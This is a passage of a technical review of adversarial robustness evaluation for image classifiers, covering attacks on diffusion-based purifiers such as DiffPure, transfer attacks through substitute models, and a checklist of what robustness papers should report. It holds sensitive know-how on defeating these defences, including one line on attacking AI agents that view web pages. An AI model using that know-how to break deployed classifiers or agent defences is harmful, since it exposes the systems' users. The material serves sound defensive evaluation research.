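DiffPure adds random noise, so the same image can get different labels on different runs, and its measured accuracy depends on how the tester scores those runs. Du and colleagues attacked the same 60 images three times. With one purification per image, accuracy was 48.3%, 56.7% and 58.3%. When they combined the results of 50 purifications per image, it was 55.0%, 56.7% and 58.3%.

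Testing the defence only once per image can make it look too strong if the attacker can try again. If an example fools the defence 10% of the time, an attacker who submits it ten times has a 65% chance of at least one success. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) raised this point in *DiffHammer*. Combining many runs is a fair test of a system that also combines runs in use, but not of one that purifies each image once and accepts repeated attempts.

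They also criticised averaging gradients over runs, the standard way to attack a randomised defence. If brightening a pixel would fool half of the runs and darkening it would fool the other half, the average gradient is zero and the attack does not change the pixel. Their own attack concentrates on the runs that are easiest to fool.

*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, a 2024 study, tested an attacker who knows the defence's random numbers in advance. It concluded that these defences evade the attack mostly by being unpredictable and can remove little of the perturbation. Nie and colleagues' own results also suggest this, since their deterministic version was much less robust.

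### How DiffPure's score fell

The table gives DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, as Du and colleagues report it. The tests used different samples of images.

| Attack | Scoring | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BPDA | 50 runs | 86.1% |
| Adjoint gradients, original DiffPure test | As published | 70.6% |
| DiffAttack | 50 runs | 61.6% |
| DiffAttack | As published | 46.9% |
| Exact gradients | One run | 45.7% |
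| Exact gradients | 50 runs | 42.8% |

DiffAttack, a 2023 attack, looks much weaker when Du and colleagues score it over 50 runs. They warn that counting an attack as successful as soon as one run fools the model can overstate the attack's strength. Critics could therefore also exaggerate how weak DiffPure is, but the exact-gradient result doesn't have this problem.

On ImageNet, with a ResNet-50 and a budget of 4/255, an attack using exact gradients reduced DiffPure's accuracy from the published 40.9% to 22%. The test used only 100 images, so the 22% has a standard error of about four points. For adversarial training, Nie and colleagues reported 65.2% on CIFAR-10 and 37.9% on ImageNet. DiffPure's accuracy under exact gradients is well below these figures on both datasets, so its reported advantage has disappeared, though the results come from different samples.

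Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, argue that the defence fails in principle. They prove that a gradient-based attack can steer the diffusion model itself, so that the "purified" images are adversarial. One version of their attack uses smooth, low-frequency changes that resemble natural variation in an image. *TARO* (2026) reports that a DiffPure variant was 0.0% accurate on CIFAR-10 under this attack. The attack limits how different the image looks rather than how much each pixel changes, so this figure isn't comparable with those in the table.

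Defenders have responded with new purifiers and stricter tests. *TARO* proposes a purifier that stayed substantially more accurate under both the low-frequency attack and adversarial examples made on the DiffPure variant. *NADD* (2026) uses a diffusion process short enough for exact gradients, and its designers averaged 20 runs when they attacked it. However, both defences were tested by their own designers, and DiffPure also looked strong when only its designers had tested it.

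Good attacks on such defences still require a lot of computation. One successful attack on a diffusion defence, described in *Keep It Real* (2025), took two days on two A100 graphics cards. These requirements limit some attackers and make it harder for researchers to test whether a defence works.

### Examples that transfer between purifiers

An attacker may not need access to the exact defence. Wang, Zheng and colleagues made adversarial examples using one small diffusion purifier with three denoising steps, then tested them on eight other purifiers. They used 40 gradient steps, averaged five runs at each step, and limited the perturbation to 4/255. The table gives error rates on 500 ImageNet-style photographs for four of those eight purifiers.

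| Target purifier | No attack | PGD on the classifier alone | BPDA | Gradients through the small purifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging filter | 13.0% | 31.4% | 77.6% | 94.2% |
| JPEG compression | 10.6% | 19.4% | 54.2% | 82.2% |
| DiffPure | 4.8% | 6.0% | 15.8% | 63.6% |
| SSNI (diffusion) | 2.2% | 6.2% | 64.0% | 91.2% |

Against an attack that ignored the defence, DiffPure made barely more mistakes than it did on clean images. When the attack went through a different purifier, DiffPure got most of the images wrong. The average across the eight purifiers is 79.5%, compared with 16.5% for PGD on the classifier. The published average of 80.4% also includes the classifier with no purifier.

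The attacker's choice of purifier mattered. Examples made through an averaging filter fooled DiffPure only 7.4% of the time, probably because they relied on details that DiffPure removes. The attacker also had a major advantage because every purifier was paired with the same ResNet-50 classifier. The experiment doesn't show how well the attack works when the attacker has to guess both the purifier and the classifier.

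The problem also affects AI agents that look at web pages. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (November 2026) tested defences on pictures of online shop pages. An attack that took the defence into account removed most of the robustness provided by JPEG compression and by a second simple transformation.

### Stronger transferred attacks that ignore the defence

Some attacks get through purifiers without being designed to. In their 2026 benchmark, Wang and colleagues tested three defences that clean the input against examples made on an undefended ResNet-50. The defences were HGD and NRP, which are networks trained to remove adversarial noise, and DiffPure. The table gives error rates at a budget of 16/255, and includes an undefended network and an adversarially trained one for comparison.

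| Attack | VGG-16, undefended | HGD | NRP | DiffPure | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 54.6% | 8.8% | 53.1% | 15.8% | 40.0% |
| Iterative FGSM | 36.5% | 5.9% | 42.3% | 8.7% | 39.7% |
| MI-FGSM | 57.9% | 17.9% | 58.5% | 13.3% | 40.6% |
| TIM | 57.9% | 25.4% | 56.6% | 32.3% | 41.7% |
| MEF | 95.3% | 86.7% | 81.6% | 44.3% | 47.6% |
| OPS | 98.8% | 98.1% | 92.5% | 88.9% | 60.9% |

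Mistakes on clean images may account for much of NRP's high error under FGSM. But HGD's error rises from 8.8% under FGSM to 98.1% under OPS, and DiffPure's rises from 15.8% to 88.9%.

The difference comes from the perturbation's pattern, not its size, because FGSM already moves nearly every pixel by the full budget. TIM is MI-FGSM plus a filter that smooths the gradient before each step. The two attacks do equally well on VGG-16, but TIM causes more than twice as many errors on DiffPure. A smooth perturbation looks less like the random noise that a diffusion model learns to remove. This fits the success of the low-frequency attack in *DiffBreak*.

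OPS computes its gradients on noisy, transformed copies of the image. A perturbation that works on those copies is more likely to survive DiffPure, which also begins by adding noise. FGSM has no step that makes its perturbations harder to remove, so a good score against it mainly shows that a defence can remove one fragile kind of perturbation.

The budget of 16/255 is four times the one in DiffPure's own ImageNet tests, so these results don't contradict its claims at 4/255. Wang, Zheng and colleagues argue that budgets this large can exaggerate transfer, because the perturbation may make the picture harder for any network to classify. In their tests on three undefended networks, OPS's average success rate fell from 71.9% at 16/255 to 14.3% at 4/255. OPS would probably also be much less effective against DiffPure at 4/255.

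At 16/255, the choice of attack reverses the ranking of the defences. HGD has the lowest error of the four under FGSM and the highest under OPS. The adversarially trained network has a much higher error than HGD or DiffPure under FGSM, but the lowest of the four under OPS.

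## What must an evaluation with substitute models report?

To tell how many mistakes an attack caused, readers need to know the network's error rate on unaltered images and which images the researchers counted. In the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, the adversarially trained network mislabelled 40.0% of images under FGSM and 39.7% under iterative FGSM. These rates are far higher than those for HGD or DiffPure, but they include mistakes the network would have made without any attack.

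### Which images count

Suppose a target mislabels 380 of 1,000 images before an attack and 400 after it, and the attack corrects none of the original mistakes. It has then cost the target 20 of its 620 correct answers. Suppose also that 500 of the altered images fool the substitute. They include those 20, another 290 that the target still gets right, and 190 that it had wrong from the start. The same experiment then gives four different success rates:

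| Images counted | Mislabelled by the target | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 400 | 40.0% |
| The 620 that the target first got right | 20 | 3.2% |
| The 500 that fooled the substitute | 210 | 42.0% |
| The 310 that meet both conditions | 20 | 6.5% |

The first rate measures how often the system is wrong while under attack, which matters to its users. The second measures what the attack itself achieved. The third has little use because most of the mistakes it counts predate the attack. The fourth applies to an attacker who tries each example on the substitute and sends only those that fool it.

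Error rates before and after the attack aren't enough to calculate the second rate. If the attack had corrected 30 of the original mistakes, it must have caused 50 new ones to reach the same total of 400, and the second rate would be 8.1%. Researchers can resolve this by publishing the target's prediction for each image before and after the attack.

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) note in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, that papers often, but not always, count an attack as successful only if the target classified the original image correctly. Some papers count any change of label, even from one wrong class to another.

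*NatADiff* (2025) reports clean errors alongside success rates, which makes the difference easy to see. PGD examples made on a ResNet-50 had a success rate of 10.5% on a large vision transformer, ViT-H, which mislabelled 10.9% of the clean images. The published average success rate for PGD is 17.6%, but this includes 99.4% on the ResNet-50 itself. On the other eight networks, the success rate averaged 7.3%, compared with a clean error of 5.7%.

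### The benchmark's adversarially trained network

Wang and colleagues define their success rate as the share of all adversarial examples that the target mislabels, and they don't report clean errors. Their adversarially trained network comes from Wong and colleagues, who trained two ImageNet versions with random-start FGSM. The 2/255 version mislabelled 39.1% of clean validation photographs, and the 4/255 version 44.6%. Wang and colleagues don't specify which one they used. *On the Adversarial Transferability of Generalized "Skip Connections"* (2024), which attacks the same released weights, uses the 4/255 version as the most common setting.

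These clean errors may not carry over exactly, because the benchmark uses different photographs, a set of 1,000 images from the 2017 competition. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) explain in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* that they collected new pictures, labelled them with a pretrained ImageNet classifier and checked the labels by hand. This process favours images that ordinary classifiers get right, but doesn't remove those that an adversarially trained network gets wrong.

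The benchmark's own results give a better estimate of the clean error. The network's error was between 38% and 51% under nearly every untargeted attack, and the lowest figure was 38.4%. An untargeted attack rarely corrects a target's mistakes, so the clean error is probably about 38%. If so, FGSM reduced the network's correct answers by only about 3%, as in the hypothetical case. OPS reduced them by about 37%, raising the error to 60.9%, and DRA reduced them by about 53%, raising the error to 70.8%.

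So the network's poor score under FGSM mostly reflects its poor accuracy on ordinary photographs. That is still a drawback of the defence, and researchers should report it separately. The same check gives a different result for NRP, the purifier with an error of 53.1% under FGSM. Another attack left NRP's error at only 15.3%, so its clean error is probably no higher than that, and FGSM must have caused most of the rest.

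### Results from several substitutes

Averaging a classifier's accuracy on examples from two substitutes can mislead. In the Defense-GAN tests by Samangouei and colleagues, classifier A was 93.1% accurate on examples from substitute B (6.9% error) and 91.4% accurate on examples from substitute E (8.6% error).

The defended classifier labels between 84.5% and 91.4% of images correctly under both attacks. The share is highest if the second attack fooled it on every image that the first did, and lowest if the two attacks fooled it on entirely different images. We can't tell from the published averages where the true figure lies in this range, but even the highest possible share is below the average of the two accuracies, 92.3%. The undefended classifier's accuracies were 63.4% and 54.3%, so it could have labeled anywhere from 17.8% to 54.3% of images correctly under both attacks.

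Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend scoring each image by its worst result, so that it counts as correct only if the target classifies it correctly under every attack tested. This also avoids inconclusive comparisons in which each of two defences does better against a different attack. They add that the single most successful attack often gives a score close to the per-image worst case, but that was a general observation and needs checking in each experiment.

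The per-image worst case applies to an attacker who can try several versions of each image, and to anyone who wants to know how many images have an adversarial example at all. An attacker who can submit only one version of each image, and gets no feedback, can't know which substitute will work best for it, so the average for the best single attack better estimates that attacker's success. Reporting both scores requires no extra attacks.

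### How good the substitute was

A low transfer rate may only mean that the researchers chose a poor substitute. Carlini and colleagues advise using a substitute as similar to the defended model as possible, trained on the same data. If the defence adds layers to an existing network, the original network is a natural choice. They also suggest using a strong adversarially trained substitute, attacking several substitutes at once, and generating examples that the substitute misclassifies with high confidence.

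The advice about adversarially trained substitutes has held up. Fenaux and colleagues found in 2025 that defended networks looked much safer than they were when tested only with undefended substitutes. *Defense That Attacks* recommends that evaluations also measure how well adversarial examples made on a model transfer to other models, since a company that publishes a robust network may be giving attackers a better substitute.

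Researchers should state what the attacker knew, including any overlap in training data, how many queries the attacker made, and whether the labels came from the whole defended system or only the classifier inside it. They should also say whether the substitute included a copy of the defence, since the attack on MagNet worked by training such a copy.

Carlini and colleagues see no justification for assuming that the attacker is unaware of the defence. Carlini and Wagner had earlier tested defences against unaware attackers, but only to show that some defences failed even then. They regret not having made this explicit, and discourage others from citing that work to support the assumption. A defence may keep some information secret, but that information must be easy to replace and impossible to work out from queries. Fresh random noise for each image meets both conditions, but a fixed random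 vector added to the classifier's output doesn't, because an attacker can subtract the expected output and recover the vector.

### The budget and the saved file

An epsilon is hard to interpret without its pixel scale, and accuracy at a single epsilon reveals little about how a network fails. The full results in *Defense That Attacks* include an adversarially trained ResNet-50 with a clean accuracy of 60.6%. The table shows its accuracy under direct attack by 20-step PGD and by MIG, a momentum attack that averages gradients along a path to the image.

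| Budget | PGD | MIG |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 45.3% | 48.3% |
| 2/255 | 31.5% | 37.4% |
| 3/255 | 20.6% | 26.4% |
| 4/255 | 13.2% | 20.0% |
| 5/255 | 8.2% | 16.1% |

A researcher could truthfully report this network's accuracy as 48.3% or 8.2%, depending on the budget. A curve of accuracy against budget shows both figures and helps expose faulty tests. If an attack's success rate falls as the budget grows, the attack is probably failing to find adversarial examples that exist. A budget of 0.5 on a 0-to-1 scale can turn any image solid grey, so no classifier should beat random guessing at that budget. The useful range of budgets depends on the images. Carlini and colleagues note that people can often read MNIST digits with noise of 0.3, while noise of 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable.

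Many studies also test images that no attacker could send as an ordinary file, because the pixel values aren't whole grey levels. For example, an iterative attack with a budget of 1/255 might take ten steps of a tenth of a grey level each. A pixel that moves up seven times and down three ends 0.4 levels higher, and saving the image rounds that change to zero. With a budget of 16/255 and steps of 1.6 levels, the same pixel would end 6.4 levels higher, and saving would leave a change of 6.

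Kurakin and colleagues point out that rounding to 8 bits can sometimes defeat the tiny perturbations of the L-BFGS attack. Wang and colleagues recommend saving examples as PNG or JPG files before testing them. PNG only rounds the values, but JPG compression can remove part of the perturbation and push other pixels past the budget, so researchers should state the format and measure the perturbation in the saved file.

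### Weights, computing cost and chance

"ResNet-50" is an architecture, and many sets of weights exist for it. According to Wang and colleagues, the newer ResNet weights in the torchvision library were trained with stronger data augmentation and are more robust. An attack may therefore look weaker than an older one just because its designers used newer weights. Wang and colleagues recommend the library's default weights, but the default can change, so a paper should give the exact version of the weights it used.

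Publishing the weights and code is safer still. Carlini and colleagues report that researchers re-examining a set of defences from a 2018 conference spent five times as long rebuilding them as testing their security. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) re-evaluated thirteen defences, using the source code of all thirteen to find weaknesses the original tests might have missed.

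Wang and colleagues also ask researchers to report how much computation an attack uses. The number of gradient calculations per image is a convenient measure because it doesn't depend on the graphics card. They recommend comparing attacks only within a category, such as input transformations, because attackers can combine methods from different categories. This makes sense for judging whether a new idea improves on earlier ones, but it's the wrong way to judge a defence, because an attacker will use whatever works best.

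Results vary by chance with the choice of images, the training of the substitute, the attack and sometimes the defence. With 1,000 images, a rate near 40% has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. On the benchmark's adversarially trained network, the results for FGSM and iterative FGSM differ by three images.

Repeated runs may agree closely or vary widely. Samangouei and colleagues report a spread of 0.01 points for Defense-GAN on MNIST at an epsilon of 0.25, but 1.7 points on Fashion-MNIST at 0.2. Wong and colleagues trained an ImageNet network at 4/255, and its accuracy under PGD fell only from 30.28% to 30.18% when the attack used ten random starts instead of one. Neither result measures how much the transfer rate changes when an attacker retrains the substitute with a new seed, so a test should include several substitutes trained in the same way.

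If the defence makes random choices, Carlini and colleagues suggest first holding them fixed and checking that the attack succeeds. If it doesn't, the attack is probably faulty. Once it succeeds, researchers can restore the randomness gradually and see how much protection it adds. They should also state how many attempts the attacker gets for each image.

### When the attack stops

An attack that stops as soon as it fools the substitute usually transfers poorly, so a paper should state the stopping rule as well as the budget.

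For a white-box attack, Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the number of steps and checking that the success rate doesn't rise. If it does, the attack needed more steps. They also warn that something may be wrong if an iterative attack does worse than a single-step one. These checks work on the model that supplies the gradients, but not on a transfer target, where iterative FGSM often does worse than FGSM even when both work properly.

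More steps can help or hurt transfer. Trying several settings and reporting the one that fooled the target most often uses the target's outputs, which an attacker without queries wouldn't have. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the number of steps on a third network and testing on the target once. The same applies to choosing when to stop training the substitute, because its transfer rate can peak well before its accuracy does.

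For an attack with no fixed budget, the informative figure is the average or median size of the perturbation, not the success rate.

### Why transfer gives only an upper bound

A classifier's robust accuracy is the share of images that it classifies correctly under every permitted perturbation. A transferred attack tries only one or a few perturbations per image. If any of them succeeds, the image isn't robust, but if they all fail, another permitted perturbation might still succeed. Accuracy under transferred attacks can therefore be higher than robust accuracy but never lower, provided that both are measured with the same images, budget and rules for any randomness.

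The gap between transferred and white-box attacks can be very large. Wong and colleagues found that white-box PGD with a budget of 4/255 cut the accuracy of their 4/255 network from 55.5% to 30.2%, and with a budget of 2/255 cut that of their 2/255 network from 60.9% to 43.4%. In the benchmark, one of these networks was 60.0% accurate on transferred FGSM examples with a budget of 16/255. The two tests used different photographs, but the direct attack did far more damage with a quarter of the budget or less.

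A proof can give a lower bound on a model's accuracy under attack. Wong and colleagues used an exact method to verify small digit classifiers trained with random-start FGSM. At an epsilon of 0.1, accuracy under PGD was 97.5% and verified accuracy was 96.8%, so PGD had missed very little. At 0.3, the exact calculation would have taken too long. Carlini and colleagues add that such proofs cover only the images tested.

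Without a proof, confidence in a defence has to come from serious attempts to break it. Kurakin and colleagues argue that even a large set of attacks prepared in advance isn't enough, and they organised the 2017 competition so that independent teams would attack each defence. The competition was a more realistic test than one run by a defence's designers, but its results were still weaker evidence than a proof.

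### Signs of masked gradients

Comparing transferred attacks with other kinds can show whether a white-box test is reliable, because a sound white-box attack should succeed most often. The table compares attacks that use the same images and budget.

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The white-box attack succeeds most often, and very few images fall only to other attacks | No sign of masking |
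| Transferred examples succeed more often than the white-box attack | Masked gradients or a faulty white-box attack |
| An attack that uses only queries succeeds more often than the white-box attack | Masked gradients or a faulty white-box attack |
| White-box and query attacks fail, but transferred examples succeed | Masked gradients, and random or rounded outputs that also disrupt query attacks |
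| Every attack fails, even with an unlimited budget | Faulty attacks |

Carlini and colleagues recommend making this comparison image by image. Suppose a white-box attack fools the target on 600 of 1,000 images and a transferred attack fools it on 400. If the white-box attack failed on 150 of those 400, the two attacks together fool the target on 750 images, so its accuracy under attack is at most 25% rather than 40%. The averages alone would look normal. Those 150 images are also the best ones to examine to find out why the white-box attack failed.

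Testing random noise is another check that takes little compute. If any of thousands of random perturbations within the budget produces an adversarial example where the gradient-based attack found none, that attack needs improvement.

The first pattern in the table doesn't prove that a defence is sound, since all the attacks may be weak. A large gap between white-box and transferred attacks doesn't indicate masking either. PubDef, for example, resisted transferred attacks well and failed completely under white-box PGD, but it was designed to stop only transferred attacks.

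### What to report

Carlini and colleagues warn against following their own checklist mechanically, because a useless defence could satisfy every item. With that caution, a paper that tests a classifier with substitute models should give:

- the clean accuracy of every target, and how the researchers chose the images
- the number of images behind each rate, and the target's answer for each image before and after the attack
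- accuracy under each attack and substitute, and the per-image worst case over all of them, with white-box results kept separate
- the substitute's architecture, exact weights and training data, the number of queries, and what it copied of the defence
- accuracy at several budgets, with the norm, the pixel scale and the file format
- the number of steps and gradient calculations, the stopping rule, and how the researchers chose them
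- the spread over random seeds, and the number of attempts allowed against a random defence
- results from white-box attacks designed for the defence and from query attacks on the same images
- the code, the trained models and the saved adversarial images
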